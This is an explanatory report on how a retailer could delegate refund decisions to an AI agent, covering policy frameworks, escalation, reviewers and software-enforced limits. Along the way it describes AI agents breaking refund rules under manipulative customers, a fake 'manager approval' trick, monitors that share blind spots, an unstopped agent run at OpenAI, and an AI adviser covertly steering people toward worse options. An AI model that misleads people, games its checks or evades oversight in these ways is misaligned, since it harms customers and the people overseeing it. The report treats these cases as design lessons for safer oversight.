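Arora and colleagues divide their Agentic Delegation Policy into six parts. The retailer's entries below are illustrations.

| Part | What it settles | The retailer's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The goal, whom it serves, what counts as success and when to stop | Settle disputes over household goods; hand over if the customer rejects the same offer twice |
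| Authority | Which actions belong to each of the three tiers | Replace or refund items under $50; propose exceptions; never admit liability |
| Information | Which sources to trust, which one prevails, and what to remember | Trust the courier's record over a customer's memory of dates; delete the agent's notes when the dispute closes |
| Coordination | When to ask, hand over or deal with contradictory results | Ask about the damage before offering money; escalate if courier and warehouse records conflict |
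| Assurance | Checks, logs and rehearsed attacks | Log the evidence for each payment; rehearse a customer who claims a manager's approval |
| Evolution | How people approve and reverse changes | Rerun the boundary cases before changing the model; keep the old version ready |

Stop conditions are easy to forget. Arora and colleagues point out that "keep trying" is itself a decision about what the system should do, and that leaving out a stop condition often causes runaway behaviour. Their hospital agent stops if information missing from a patient's chart is still missing after two hours.

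The information part separates what an agent remembers during one case from what it keeps afterwards. Once a patient's episode of care ends, the hospital agent may keep anonymised patterns but needs authorisation to keep anything that identifies the patient. A similar restriction would prevent the retailer's agent from being more lenient with one customer's refund because the previous customer left a flattering review. The owner would still need a separate count of payments per customer to enforce the limit of two in 90 days.

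Arora and colleagues want the assurance part written before launch rather than after an incident. They cite an index of 30 deployed agents in which the developers of 25 disclosed no internal safety evaluation. Some may have tested their agents without publishing the results, but a buyer can't tell which ones did. The length of the whole document should depend on the risk, so an agent that only answers questions about delivery dates needs little more than its basic boundaries.

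Two similar documents appeared in 2026. One, the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action*, written with the consultancy Capgemini, proposes an "Agent Capability and Authorization Profile" of seven sections. The profile covers many of the same topics but adds a test for when each section is complete. The section on authority, for example, is complete only when every action with serious consequences has a named checkpoint and approver. The deployment owner and a separate risk owner must both approve the draft before anyone builds the controls. This would stop the retailer's sales department from widening the agent's authority on its own.

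The other is Jonny Holmström's "delegation contract", from *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* (City University of Hong Kong Press, 2026). Holmström is an information-systems professor at Umeå University in Sweden, not the economist Bengt Holmström. His contract is an internal record with no legal force, and it lists the evidence an agent must have before it acts. In his example, an agent that answers billing questions must have the invoice record, the account status, an approved help article and a successful match with the ledger before it sends a message about an invoice. He also warns that authority can grow without anyone deciding to extend it. If a drafting tool gains a one-click send button, the agent's suggestions start going out as the company's commitments.

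The retailer could use Arora and colleagues' six parts, add the Forum's named approvers, and list required evidence as Jonny Holmström does. It would still have no example to follow for letting an agent spend money on its own. Holmström's billing agent may never waive a fee without a person's approval. In a worked example from Product Compass, a newsletter for product managers, a support agent needs approval for goodwill credits and leaves refunds to people. There is also no evidence yet that any of these documents improves an agent's decisions, and the Forum calls its own profile an early contribution.

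### Stating a trade-off

Arora and colleagues' purpose part covers the goal and the criteria for success, but not which goal takes priority when two conflict. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) includes this in a proposed "normative agenda", which people write before the agent acts and revise after inspecting what it did. The agenda lists the agent's purposes and their priority in a conflict, the limits of its authority, the considerations that apply when the rules don't settle a case, and the triggers for escalation.

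Baum and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be told in writing what matters because it can't learn this the way employees do. A new clerk picks up the company's priorities from training and colleagues, and a manager can ask whether she sees the point of a rule. In their main example, an agent manages a research leader's correspondence and declines meetings. Each refusal has a good reason, such as a full diary, but over a week the refusals fall mostly on students, because they ask at short notice. The leader considers supervising students one of her main duties. A retailer's agent could likewise have a good reason for every photograph it requests, yet over a month turn away mainly customers who can't take one.

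Instructions can start by ranking the agent's aims. Product Compass gives its support agent the order "Trust > Speed > Cost". Read strictly, that order would justify spending any sum for the slightest gain in trust. Askell and Carlsmith avoid this problem by making their ranking of Claude's priorities "holistic rather than strict". Higher priorities should generally dominate, but lower ones should do more than break ties. The model must still judge how much of one aim to give up for another.

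A retailer can give more exact instructions because it knows how much money some aims are worth. It can tell the agent to risk up to $50 on a customer whose account of events fits the records, and to spend nothing extra to end a conversation sooner. The second instruction matters because the agents in the complaint tests often spent money to end conversations. The agent shouldn't weigh some aims against money at all. For example, it shouldn't weigh a customer's statutory right to a remedy against the monthly budget.

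Product Compass also recommends listing what must not get worse while the agent pursues its aims. An agent told to reduce escalations may keep cases it should pass on. The retailer could count a fall in escalations as an improvement only if the number of customers who come back about the same dispute does not rise.

Examples can then show where a limit lies. OpenAI's Model Spec uses short ones, usually with an acceptable and an unacceptable reply to a hard request near a boundary. The company uses few examples and removes irrelevant complications. The retailer should test its own examples before adding them, since the complaint agents handled cases better with a written procedure alone than with a procedure and past cases. Those cases were past decisions rather than pairs written to mark a boundary, which may or may not explain the result.

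People can test the wording before an agent uses it. Product Compass suggests giving the specification to another person and asking whether they would make the same decisions under pressure. If two reviewers each decide 20 old disputes using only the text, the test costs $240, and each disagreement points to a passage that needs rewriting.

### Rewriting "resolve disputes generously"

The instruction "resolve disputes generously" could mean paying more, believing more, or waiving more deadlines. It doesn't mention what the company would give up for any of these, or when generosity should stop. A usable version for broken goods might read:

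> Always give customers what the law and our terms require. Where those leave the matter open, our priorities, in order, are to avoid turning away honest customers, to give customers with the same problem the same remedy, and to save money. Risk up to $50 on a customer whose story fits the records, but spend nothing extra to end a conversation sooner. When a customer reports that an item under $50 arrived broken, check the courier's record, then ask when the customer opened the parcel and which part was broken. If the answers fit the record and the customer has had fewer than two payments from us in the past 90 days, accept the claim, up to 14 days after the return window closes. We ask for photographs only to discourage false claims, so don't insist on one. Send a replacement, or refund the price if the item is out of stock or a replacement wouldn't help the customer. Change an offer when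 you learn a new fact, not because the customer objects. Never refuse a claim because you doubt the story. If the answers don't fit the record, or these instructions don't cover the case, promise nothing and pass the case to a reviewer with your recommendation.

The lamp customer writes on day 32 and doesn't include a photograph. The courier's record confirms the delivery date she gives. She says she opened the box that evening and found the glass shade cracked. She has received no payments in the past 90 days, so the agent sends a second lamp. Changing one fact at a time shows where the limits are.

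| Change to the lamp case | What the agent does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp worked for a week, then failed | Applies the instructions for faulty goods | It didn't arrive broken |
| The courier's record shows that the parcel went back to the warehouse | Escalates with a recommendation | Her account doesn't fit the record |
| She writes on day 50 | Escalates with a recommendation | Nobody has delegated an exception that long, but the law may still entitle her to a remedy |
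| She wants cash instead and threatens a bad review | Repeats the offer of a replacement | A threat is not a new fact about the lamp |
| She is moving abroad before a replacement could arrive | Refunds $45 | A replacement would be no use to her |

Most of the new text is rules, but the agent still has to judge whether the answers fit the record and whether a replacement would be useful, and form a recommendation when it escalates.

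The text gives the reason for requesting photographs so that the agent can recognise when the request serves no purpose. To support giving reasons, Product Compass cites Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, which found that models handle new situations better when they learn why an action is right. That research studied training, so it is only indirect evidence about written instructions.

The instructions don't include a confidence figure, because the agent may be badly calibrated. If reviewers check a sample of the claims that pass the two questions and find that fewer than about 88% are valid, either the $50 limit is too high for this group or the questions are too easy to answer falsely.

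### What happened at Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, gave an AI assistant most of its customer service chats and later appeared to change its mind, which some commentators blame on the aims it gave the assistant. FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats* reprints the company's announcement of the assistant's first month of results. The assistant had 2.3 million conversations and did the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers resolved their requests in under 2 minutes, compared with 11 before. They were about as satisfied as customers served by human agents, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%.

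The announcement came early in 2024. That December, Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna had stopped hiring. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had presented the company's results through an AI-generated version of himself to prove that AI could ultimately replace all jobs. Klarna began hiring customer service staff again in 2025. Finextra described this as an acknowledgment that people often still want to talk to a human, while Klarna said it was "evolving" its strategy.

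Siemiatkowski denied that the project had failed. OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO* reports that he said the headlines were wrong and AI was getting more of the service work. According to CX Today's *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, he wanted AI to handle simple tasks and skilled people to handle complex inquiries. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* reports that by early 2026 the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents. Klarna was recruiting some of its customers to log in when demand rose, and was presenting human help as a premium service.

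Nate's Newsletter's *Klarna saved $60 million and broke its company*, one commentator's account, argues that the assistant worked but pursued what Klarna could measure rather than what it needed. It recommends "intent engineering", which means putting a company's goals, values and trade-offs into a form that an agent can act on. That advice is sensible, and much of the delegation policy follows it, but Klarna is weak evidence for it. The published results don't show what instructions the assistant had, and they cover satisfaction and repeat inquiries as well as speed. Sequoia Capital's *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, an investor's summary of an interview, credits the success to clear instructions and good documentation.

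The averages may have hidden a problem with difficult cases. Suppose satisfaction rises from 80% to 84% in the simplest nine-tenths of chats and falls from 80% to 44% in the rest. The average stays at 80%, and the company can truthfully report no change. Klarna hasn't published figures that would confirm or rule this out.

After a hiring freeze, Klarna may also have had too few people to help customers who wanted a human however well the assistant performed. The earlier service may have been easy to match, since Siemiatkowski said customer service had historically relied on outsourced agents who knew little about the product and followed rigid templates. Offering human help as a premium service may also be good business. These explanations fit the later events at least as well as the idea that Klarna chose its aims badly, because it hired people while the assistant's workload grew. The retailer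 can guard against most of these problems by reporting results for disputed facts and simple returns separately, and by keeping a person available whatever the average result is.

### Where the instructions are silent

No policy covers every dispute, and Anthropic has already decided how Claude should fill the gaps. Anthropic calls the business that deploys Claude the "operator". If the operator's instructions don't address a case, Claude should judge from their context what the operator would most plausibly want. For example, if the operator requires formal English and a customer writes in French, Claude should consider whether the operator cared about the language or only the formality. If it can't tell, it might reply formally in both languages.

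Guessing works less well for decisions about money. "Allow exceptions where fairness calls for them" gives Claude little evidence of how generous the retailer wants to be. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to ask for clarification when something is truly ambiguous, but Claude should normally assume that the operator isn't in the conversation. Claude can ask the customer when the lamp broke, but it can't ask the retailer what "fairness" means unless the retailer has given it a way to escalate.

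Claude gives customers somewhat less latitude than operators, and is more cautious about messages that would loosen its instructions than about those that would tighten them. If a customer pastes in a note from "the manager" approving a $200 refund, Claude should trust it no more than the customer's own word. Where the retailer's aims conflict with the customer's, Claude should usually follow the retailer, but it should not work against the customer's basic interests. By default, whatever the retailer's instructions, it should tell customers what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere, and it should not help to break consumer protection law.

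OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by source in a system called the Chain of Command. A few hard rules apply to everyone. Defaults rank below these rules and are the model's best guess when neither the developer nor the user has stated a preference. Either can change the defaults within limits. When a model has to fill in details while acting, the Model Spec tells it to weigh finishing the task against the side effects. It should avoid irreversible actions and unpleasant surprises, and keep its actions in proportion to the goal.

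Preferring reversible actions is sensible in general but could mislead an agent in a refund dispute. Refusals are easier to reverse than payments, so the agent might refuse doubtful claims, the opposite of what the retailer's tiers require. The retailer's text guards against this by forbidding refusals based on doubt.

Both texts describe intended behaviour, and both companies acknowledge that their models don't always match it. OpenAI's Model Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. If the retailer changes model supplier, its own policy stays the same, but the new model may act differently in cases the policy doesn't cover.

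The retailer's text ends with instructions to promise nothing and to pass any case the text doesn't cover to a reviewer. These instructions replace the developer's default with the retailer's own. If 300 disputes a month aren't covered, reviewing them costs $1,800. The owner can also see from the reviewers' decisions which gaps recur often enough to justify a new rule.

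## Sending cases to a person

The agent sends the retailer's reviewers every dispute that the instructions don't cover and every claim that it doubts. This protects customers only if the agent stops early enough and the reviewer decides independently, and there is evidence of problems with both.

### When the agent has to stop

For each trigger, the delegation policy should state what detects it and who receives the case.

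| Trigger | Example at the retailer | What detects it | Who receives the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | A claim above the agent's limit | Payment software | Any reviewer |
| Low confidence | The customer's answers don't fit the courier's record | The agent | Any reviewer |
| Irreversible step | Destroying a returned item that the customer may want back | A list of actions in the software | A senior reviewer |
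| New kind of case | A third complaint about one product in a week | A count across all chats | The owner |
| Legal threat | The customer mentions a lawyer or an injury | A model that reads each message | Someone with legal training |
| Vulnerable customer | The customer mentions a bereavement or serious debt | A model that reads each message | A reviewer trained for such cases |
| Request for a person | The customer asks to talk to someone | A button, and a model that reads each message | Any reviewer |

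An agent's confidence may not match its accuracy, so the low-confidence trigger should rest on something observable, such as a conflict between two records. Software can count money and complaints exactly. Legal threats and vulnerability are harder to detect, because customers express them in their own words and the model handling the refund may miss them.

A separate model can check whether a case should go to a person. Atreya, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Helping Customers in Distress*, describe an agent that the British bank NatWest built to sort reports of fraud, scams and disputed payments. While the agent asks questions and classifies the case, another language model checks whether the customer seems vulnerable or wants to end the chat. If so, it directs them elsewhere, for example to a specialist team's phone line. In tests, over 90% of the model's handoffs were necessary (precision),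 and it made over 90% of the necessary handoffs (recall), in all the main handoff situations.

If 500 of the retailer's monthly disputes needed such a handoff, 90% recall would leave 50 of them with the agent. The true number could be higher, because the bank tested the model on prepared trigger phrases, and a customer in difficulty may only hint at it, for example by writing that money has been tight since the funeral, without asking for anything. The bank's automated scoring of conversations had a similar weakness. It agreed with human ratings 79% to 92% of the time on matters such as factual accuracy, but only about 60% on empathy and frustration, where chance alone would produce 50%.

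The agent's sorting also looked better in simulation than when the bank's experts tried it. With simulated customers, the best model was 30.6% more accurate than the bank's old phone menu, while the average gain in the experts' trial was 16%.

### What the agent hands over

The reviewer needs enough power to settle the case. If a $300 claim goes to someone who can approve only $100, the customer has to wait twice. The reviewer also needs a record of the case that keeps three things apart: what the company's systems show, what the customer says, and what the agent concluded. For the customer who reports her broken lamp on day 50, it might read:

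In one example, an agent sends a customer's claim to a reviewer because it is beyond the 14 extra days that the agent may allow. The customer wants a working lamp. She says that the glass shade was cracked when she opened the box and that she was away until last week. Records show delivery on the date she gives and no payments to her in the past 90 days, but it is not established whether the lamp arrived broken. She has been told that a person will decide by Thursday, and no remedy has been promised. The reviewer can replace the lamp, refund $45, or refuse the claim if the law allows it. The agent's recommendation stays hidden until the reviewer enters a first decision.

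A short summary would be quicker to read but could pass on the agent's mistake. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. A customer had paid 653 but got only 598 back. The AI agent replied that the refund had gone through and there was no issue. The worker who took over found that the refund request had left out a service fee, and returned the rest. If the worker had seen only a summary reading "refund completed, no issue", the case would have looked closed.

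While the customer waits, the agent may tell her that a person will decide, when to expect an answer, and that she should keep the lamp. It shouldn't predict the outcome, because a hopeful prediction may commit the retailer and a gloomy one may persuade an honest customer to give up. It should also stop asking for evidence unless the reviewer wants some.

### Deadlines and silence

A deadline should cover the whole wait. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), which examines how AI developers are handing their own research over to AI agents, proposes separately timing how long it takes to flag a problem, start reviewing it and fix it. In one incident at OpenAI, monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but nobody stopped the run for another 2.5 hours. A company that measured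 only its first response would have counted this as a success. The retailer should likewise measure the time from escalation until the customer has the money or the replacement. It could allow two working days for most cases, and a few hours for injuries and vulnerable customers.

The policy also has to state what happens if nobody answers. Without a stated default, silence works as a refusal, because the customer still has a broken lamp. The default should depend on the harm that a wrong decision would do:

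- If the claim is under $50, the agent pays it and counts the payment towards the monthly total.
- If the claim is larger, it goes to another reviewer and then to the owner.
- If the agent has proposed blocking an account, the proposal lapses.
- If the case involves an injury or a legal threat, the software calls a named person until someone responds.

The agent should never gain authority over a larger claim because people are busy. Even the $50 default carries a risk, since dishonest customers may discover that doubtful claims succeed in busy weeks. The owner should therefore check the number of defaults every week and treat more than a handful as a sign that the retailer has too few reviewers.

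### The experiment at Taobao

The best evidence on how escalation works in practice comes from a randomized experiment that Alibaba ran on Taobao in August 2024. Alibaba had built an AI agent that could settle standard queries, many of them about payments, by following the company's written procedures. A human worker was responsible for each of the agent's chats and could take over at any time. Two algorithms could also transfer a chat to that worker. One looked for requests beyond the agent's abilities, and the other for signs of frustration or doubt.

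The experiment involved 647 workers. From 15 to 31 August, 302 of them supervised the agent while handling the non-standard chats themselves, and the other 345 handled all their chats themselves. The two weeks before served as a baseline. The data cover 680,676 chats, of which 39,432 were standard. Customers rated about 17% of the chats on a scale from 1 to 5.

The AI agent shortened standard chats by about 15% on average but lowered their ratings by 0.41 points. Customers were not clearly more likely to contact Taobao again about the same problem within seven days, although an analysis by the hour instead of by the day found a rise of 2.5 percentage points. In the supervising workers' other chats, ratings rose by 0.09 points and workers switched away less often. Because standard chats were few, ratings across all chats did not change significantly.

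Wang and colleagues then compared the agent's chats with similar ones that people had handled from start to finish.

| What happened in the chat | Number of AI chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An algorithm escalated it for technical reasons | 4,879 (44%) | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| An algorithm escalated it for frustration | 954 (9%) | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
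| The worker took over unprompted | 1,362 (12%) | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| The agent finished alone | 3,874 (35%) | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

The durations differ from the published percentages, such as 40.8% for frustration, because Wang and colleagues read logarithmic coefficients directly as percentages, while the table converts the coefficients.

A person could put things right, with some delay, when a request was beyond the agent's abilities, but usually not when the algorithm had detected frustration. Weighting each row's change in rating by its number of chats, about two-thirds of the total fall comes from the last row of the table, the chats that never reached a person. Those customers did not come back more often, so their problems were probably solved as often as before. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to the agent's style of communication.

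### How far to trust the comparison

Random assignment supports the 0.41-point fall but not the separate rows, because frustration was not randomly assigned. For the rows, Wang and colleagues used propensity-score matching. They used twelve characteristics to estimate how likely each chat was to be one of the agent's, then paired the agent's chats with the human-handled chats whose probabilities were closest. The characteristics included the type of problem, the customer's history and the worker's earlier performance. A language model also rated how upset and how urgent the customer's first message was. They were able to match 11,069 of the agent's 11,507 chats.

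The two chats in a pair start out alike, but the method sorts only the agent's chats by what happened next. Every agent chat in the frustration row went badly enough for an algorithm to detect it, while its partner only began in the same mood and may have gone well, so the comparison probably exaggerates the harm in that row. By the same reasoning, two other results are stronger than they look. The chats that the agent finished alone had gone smoothly, yet their ratings were still 0.86 points lower. Technical escalations involved requests that the agent could not handle, yet they did as well as ordinary human service.

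Wang and colleagues found that the frustration algorithm tended to act late in a chat, after annoyance had built up, while workers who stepped in unprompted did so much earlier. After a late takeover, workers sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with about 10 after other takeovers. They also asked for less information and took the initiative less often, though they showed about as much empathy. The researchers suggest that these workers put in less effort because they thought the chat was past saving.

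This is plausible but not established. The differences in effort are small, and a worker who takes over late may have fewer questions left to ask. The evidence on ratings is also thin, since each of the two figures is based on fewer than 450 ratings, even counting the human-handled partners. The drops of 0.93 and 0.52 points are only about 1.6 standard errors apart, so chance could explain the gap. Chance is a less likely explanation for the difference in repeat contacts, which is more than three standard errors. Pay may also have discouraged effort, since Wang and colleagues describe a quality bonus for the non-standard chats but pay based only on volume for the standard ones.

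Alibaba extended the system to all its workers on 1 September 2024, and the paper gives no results from after that date. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the agent would probably fail in fewer chats today. But customers who dislike how an agent talks to them wouldn't necessarily give higher ratings.

The retailer can still act on the point about timing, because early triggers are easy to write. The agent can hand over a case after a second rejected offer, and also when a customer asks the same question twice, without waiting for an angry message. A visible button for reaching a person also helps dissatisfied but polite customers, whom a frustration detector would miss.

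### How many cases reviewers can take

Early triggers produce more escalations, and reviewers have limited time. The retailer's tiers send 1,200 cases a month to reviewers, and its instructions don't cover another 300. These 1,500 cases are 15% of the 10,000 disputes. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes 250 hours and costs $9,000.

If a full-time reviewer spends 125 hours a month on cases, two reviewers could do the work only if cases arrived at a perfectly even rate, which they don't. For a single reviewer with cases that arrive at random and vary in length, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 10 × *u* / (1 − *u*) minutes, where *u* is the share of time the reviewer is busy. The wait is 40 minutes at 80% and more than three hours at 95%. At 100% the queue grows without limit. Two reviewers who share a queue have shorter waits, but these also rise steeply near full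 capacity, so the retailer needs a third reviewer. The random checks on one payment in ten would add about 200 cases, or 33 hours, a month, and three reviewers would then be busy about 75% of the time.

Suppose the retailer keeps two reviewers and escalations rise to 18%. The backlog grows by 300 cases a month, and after three months 900 customers are waiting about 18 days each. A sudden surge is worse. Pistillo and colleagues consider an incident that produces 5,000 warnings at an AI company whose staff can review about 50 a week. Clearing them would take almost two years.

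A long wait can make escalation the wrong choice. If a $45 claim is 80% likely to be valid, paying it without review has an expected loss of $9, while a prompt review costs $6. But if a share *d* of honest customers leave for good during the wait, and each departure costs $40, the review costs 6 + 40 × 0.8 × *d* dollars. Paying without review is cheaper once more than about 9% of them leave. If a quarter leave, the review costs $14. A slow queue also drives away honest customers rather than dishonest claimants, who lose nothing by waiting.

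When the queue gets too long, the owner can add reviewers or let the agent pay more of the plausible claims on its own. The agent shouldn't raise its own limit in response to a long queue, because then anyone who could flood the queue could also raise the limit. The owner also shouldn't just ask reviewers to work faster. Handling 1,800 cases in 250 hours leaves about eight minutes for each instead of ten, and the easiest way for reviewers to save those two minutes is to accept whatever the agent recommends.

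### Whether the reviewer really decides

Pistillo and colleagues warn that formal approval by a person doesn't guarantee that a person made the decision. They cite the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole on how principals generally tend to ratify what their agents propose. For AI agents, they cite a trial in which people chose their agent's favoured option 86% of the time.

The figure comes from *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, an Anthropic study by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin. Fifty specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, analysed data with an AI coding agent. They had to estimate how an advisory programme had affected members of an invented farming cooperative and recommend whether to extend or end the programme. They made four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent (Turner,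 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent argued honestly for that option, and the participants didn't know about the coin flip.

Participants would have agreed with the agent about 50% of the time if it had not influenced them. They were 53 percentage points more likely to switch positions when the agent argued against the one they had already taken than when it agreed. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

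The 86% is weaker support for Pistillo and colleagues' point than it first appears, because it describes choices made during an analysis and their point concerns people who approve or reject a proposal. The nearest equivalent in the trial is the final recommendation, where the agent's lean shifted the result by 17 points, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). Following the agent also wasn't a mistake, since both options were defensible. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report, the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started.

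Working with the agent also had benefits. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, states that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it. A reviewer who ignored all the agent's findings would probably make worse decisions.

The trial is still relevant to the retailer because the disputes it escalates often have more than one defensible answer. Other research suggests that people also follow plainly bad advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises an experiment with 233 people, some of whom consulted an AI adviser with hidden instructions to promote a worse option. In financial decisions, preference for the worse options rose by up to 38 percentage points, and more than three-quarters of the people these advisers misled called them helpful.

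Experience may not protect reviewers from bias in what they are shown. In research described by The Transmitter, listing prices that researchers had manipulated swayed estate agents as much as students, but the estate agents mostly denied it. Expertise does seem to help people find outright errors. Iqbal (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, reports on 20 professionals who did the same data-science task with an AI agent. Those who delegated more completed more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts stopped more often to examine the agent's work.

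These findings are why the handover record hides the agent's recommendation. IT之家 reports that the trial's researchers similarly suggest having the agent ask for the user's view first or give the best arguments for both sides. If entering a first decision takes an extra minute, it adds 25 hours of work a month for the retailer.

The retailer can also measure how much the agent influences reviewers. For a month, it could show reviewers the agent's recommendation at the start for a random half of doubtful claims and hide it for the other half. Suppose reviewers refuse 60% of the claims the agent would refuse when they see its recommendation, and 40% when they don't. Seeing the recommendation then raises the refusal rate by 20 percentage points. With 200 claims in each half, chance would rarely produce such a gap.

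### Planting bad recommendations

That comparison can reveal influence but not whether reviewers are paying attention. To test attention, Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flawed proposals among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers override. Other fields already run such tests. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray displays, and American clinical laboratories must analyse samples whose results only the tester knows. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind on the people who review AI agents' work at AI companies.

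At the retailer, a planted case might recommend refusing a customer's claim because she reported the damage too late, although the courier's record shows that she wrote on the day of delivery. Other planted cases should recommend paying claims that the records contradict, or reviewers may learn that paying is always the safe answer. The customers must be invented and the software must block any payment, so that no one is harmed if a reviewer misses a planted case.

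Twenty planted cases a month cost $120. If reviewers catch 12 of them, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, so one month gives only a rough estimate. If they catch 72 of 120 over six months, the range narrows to about 51% to 69%. Even that may be too high, because people take more care when they suspect a test. The method works only where one answer is clearly wrong, so the retailer also needs the comparison with hidden recommendations.

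A low score would also weaken the retailer's position if a court had to apply the SCHUFA ruling to its agent's proposals.

### A second AI as the reviewer

Another AI agent could review all 1,500 cases within minutes for a few dollars, and AI developers already rely heavily on such checks. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and that people review about 50 of them. They also warn that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they check.

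Having a second agent check the first loses most of its benefit if the two share blind spots. Suppose the retailer's agent wrongly recommends refusal in 10% of valid claims, and the second agent misses 10% of those mistakes. If the two err independently, only 1% of valid claims end in a wrong refusal. But if 60% of the first agent's mistakes come from a shared bias, and the second agent misses all of those, the figure is 6.4%. The lenient AI manager in Anthropic's shop, which ran on the same model as the shopkeeper, is a warning of this risk. In separate research, Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced solutions that were more effective than those of single agents but less in line with what people wanted. Those agents were working towards a common goal, so the result applies only loosely to a reviewer whose job is to object.

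A model from another developer may have different leanings, but it would disagree too often. If the two models matched 27% of the time, as in the Amazon test, escalating every disagreement would send reviewers about 290 of the retailer's 400 cases like the lamp, or 49 hours of work. The disagreements also wouldn't show which model was right.

A second agent is more useful for questions that have a definite answer, such as whether the first agent looked up the courier's record, asked when the customer opened the box, and copied the dates correctly into the handover record. Reviewers would then spend less of their ten minutes checking and more on the judgement. The second agent can't take over that judgement where a customer has a legal right to human intervention.

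## Making the limits hold in software

Even with reviewers for the doubtful cases, the retailer's agent will settle most disputes alone. In those disputes, its limits hold only if software can block a payment that breaks them.

### From the model's proposal to the payment

A language model can move money only by writing a request to use a tool, such as a request to refund $45 on a particular order, which ordinary software then carries out. The retailer can place a limit at four points between the model's request and the payment. Suppose the lamp customer has pressed for $200, payable to a card she didn't use for the order, and the model requests it.

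| Where the limit sits | What it can do about the $200 request | What still gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| The written instructions | Make the model less likely to propose it | Anything the model proposes anyway |
| The tool's parameters, the fields that the model fills in | Reject any amount above $50, or leave out the field for a card number | A fourth $45 refund to the same customer |
| A separate policy check, which runs before the tool | Compare the request with the order, the customer's earlier payments and the steps taken so far | A false claim that fits the records |
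| The payment system | Block any refund larger than the original payment, or any that exceeds the day's total | A wrong refund of an ordinary size, and anything given as goods or store credit |

Only instructions can cover a question like whether a replacement would be any use to the customer, but nothing forces the model to follow them. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) tested a retail rule that refunds must go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. It reports that agents broke the rule even though it was in their instructions, including agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model at the time. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) found that written policies alone do not reliably withstand manipulative customers.

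Anything the retailer can decide in advance is better built into the tool. If the model supplies only an order number and a choice between "replace" and "refund the price", the software can look up the price and the original card, which leaves no amount to haggle over. However, a refund to an expired card will fail, and a person will have to sort it out.

A limit in the payment system still works when other software has a fault, but only if it applies to the agent's account in that system and not just to one tool. Otherwise a second tool that reaches the same system, perhaps one for cancelling orders, could pay out without limit. The payment system has no record of store credit, so the retailer has to cap that elsewhere.

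### What a policy check can read

Most of the retailer's rules depend on facts that aren't in the request. *LedgerAgent* (2026) gives the example of a customer who wants a refund on a Mastercard. The card is in the customer's profile, so it passes a general test for valid payment methods. A more specific test compares it with the order's payment history, which lists only a gift card, and blocks the refund. The model receives the reason and tells the customer, who accepts a refund to the gift card. Because the software checks stored data instead of interpreting the conversation, a persuasive customer can't influence the result.

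Programmers can write such checks by hand, but software can also derive them from a written policy. *NOMOS* (2026) does this for airline rules, such as a maximum of five passengers or three gift cards per reservation. A check can only use information that it receives. Under one retail instruction, the agent had to collect all the items to be changed into a list before using a tool. *NOMOS* attached this rule to the two tools whose requests contain a list of items, and dropped it from two others whose requests don't. Similarly, a check can't apply the retailer's extra 14 days for broken goods if it can't look up the delivery date.

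Some rules can only be checked by reading the conversation. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), a separate model answers narrow yes/no questions about a proposed action, while code checks whatever can be determined with certainty from the records. In the lamp case, code can check the price, the date and the number of earlier payments, and the model would answer whether the customer said when she opened the parcel and which part was broken. Narrow questions are easier to answer than "is this refund fair?", but the model can still get them wrong.

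A check may also need to know what happened earlier, or what another agent did. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that records messages, tool requests and results across several agents, and tests each proposed action against if-then rules. The monitor treats any unrecorded fact as false, so one of their example rules blocks a protected action unless an approval is on record. If one rule allows an action and another forbids it, the monitor blocks it. If no rule applies, the monitor follows a default that the company chooses. The retailer should choose escalation, since customers would experience a silent block as a refusal.

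Palumbo and colleagues offer a formal guarantee of correctness, but it assumes that the policy expresses what the company wants and that the recorded facts are true. If a driver leaves a parcel at the wrong house and marks it as delivered, the check will correctly apply the retailer's rules to a false delivery date.

### Testing a cap and a required order

In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), Stettler, Girardet and colleagues used a simulation to compare instructions with enforced limits. They work for Skilder, which develops the system they tested. In one scenario, someone asked for an immediate $1,200 refund, and the agent was supposed to pay nothing and escalate the request. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each ran the scenario ten times per set-up.

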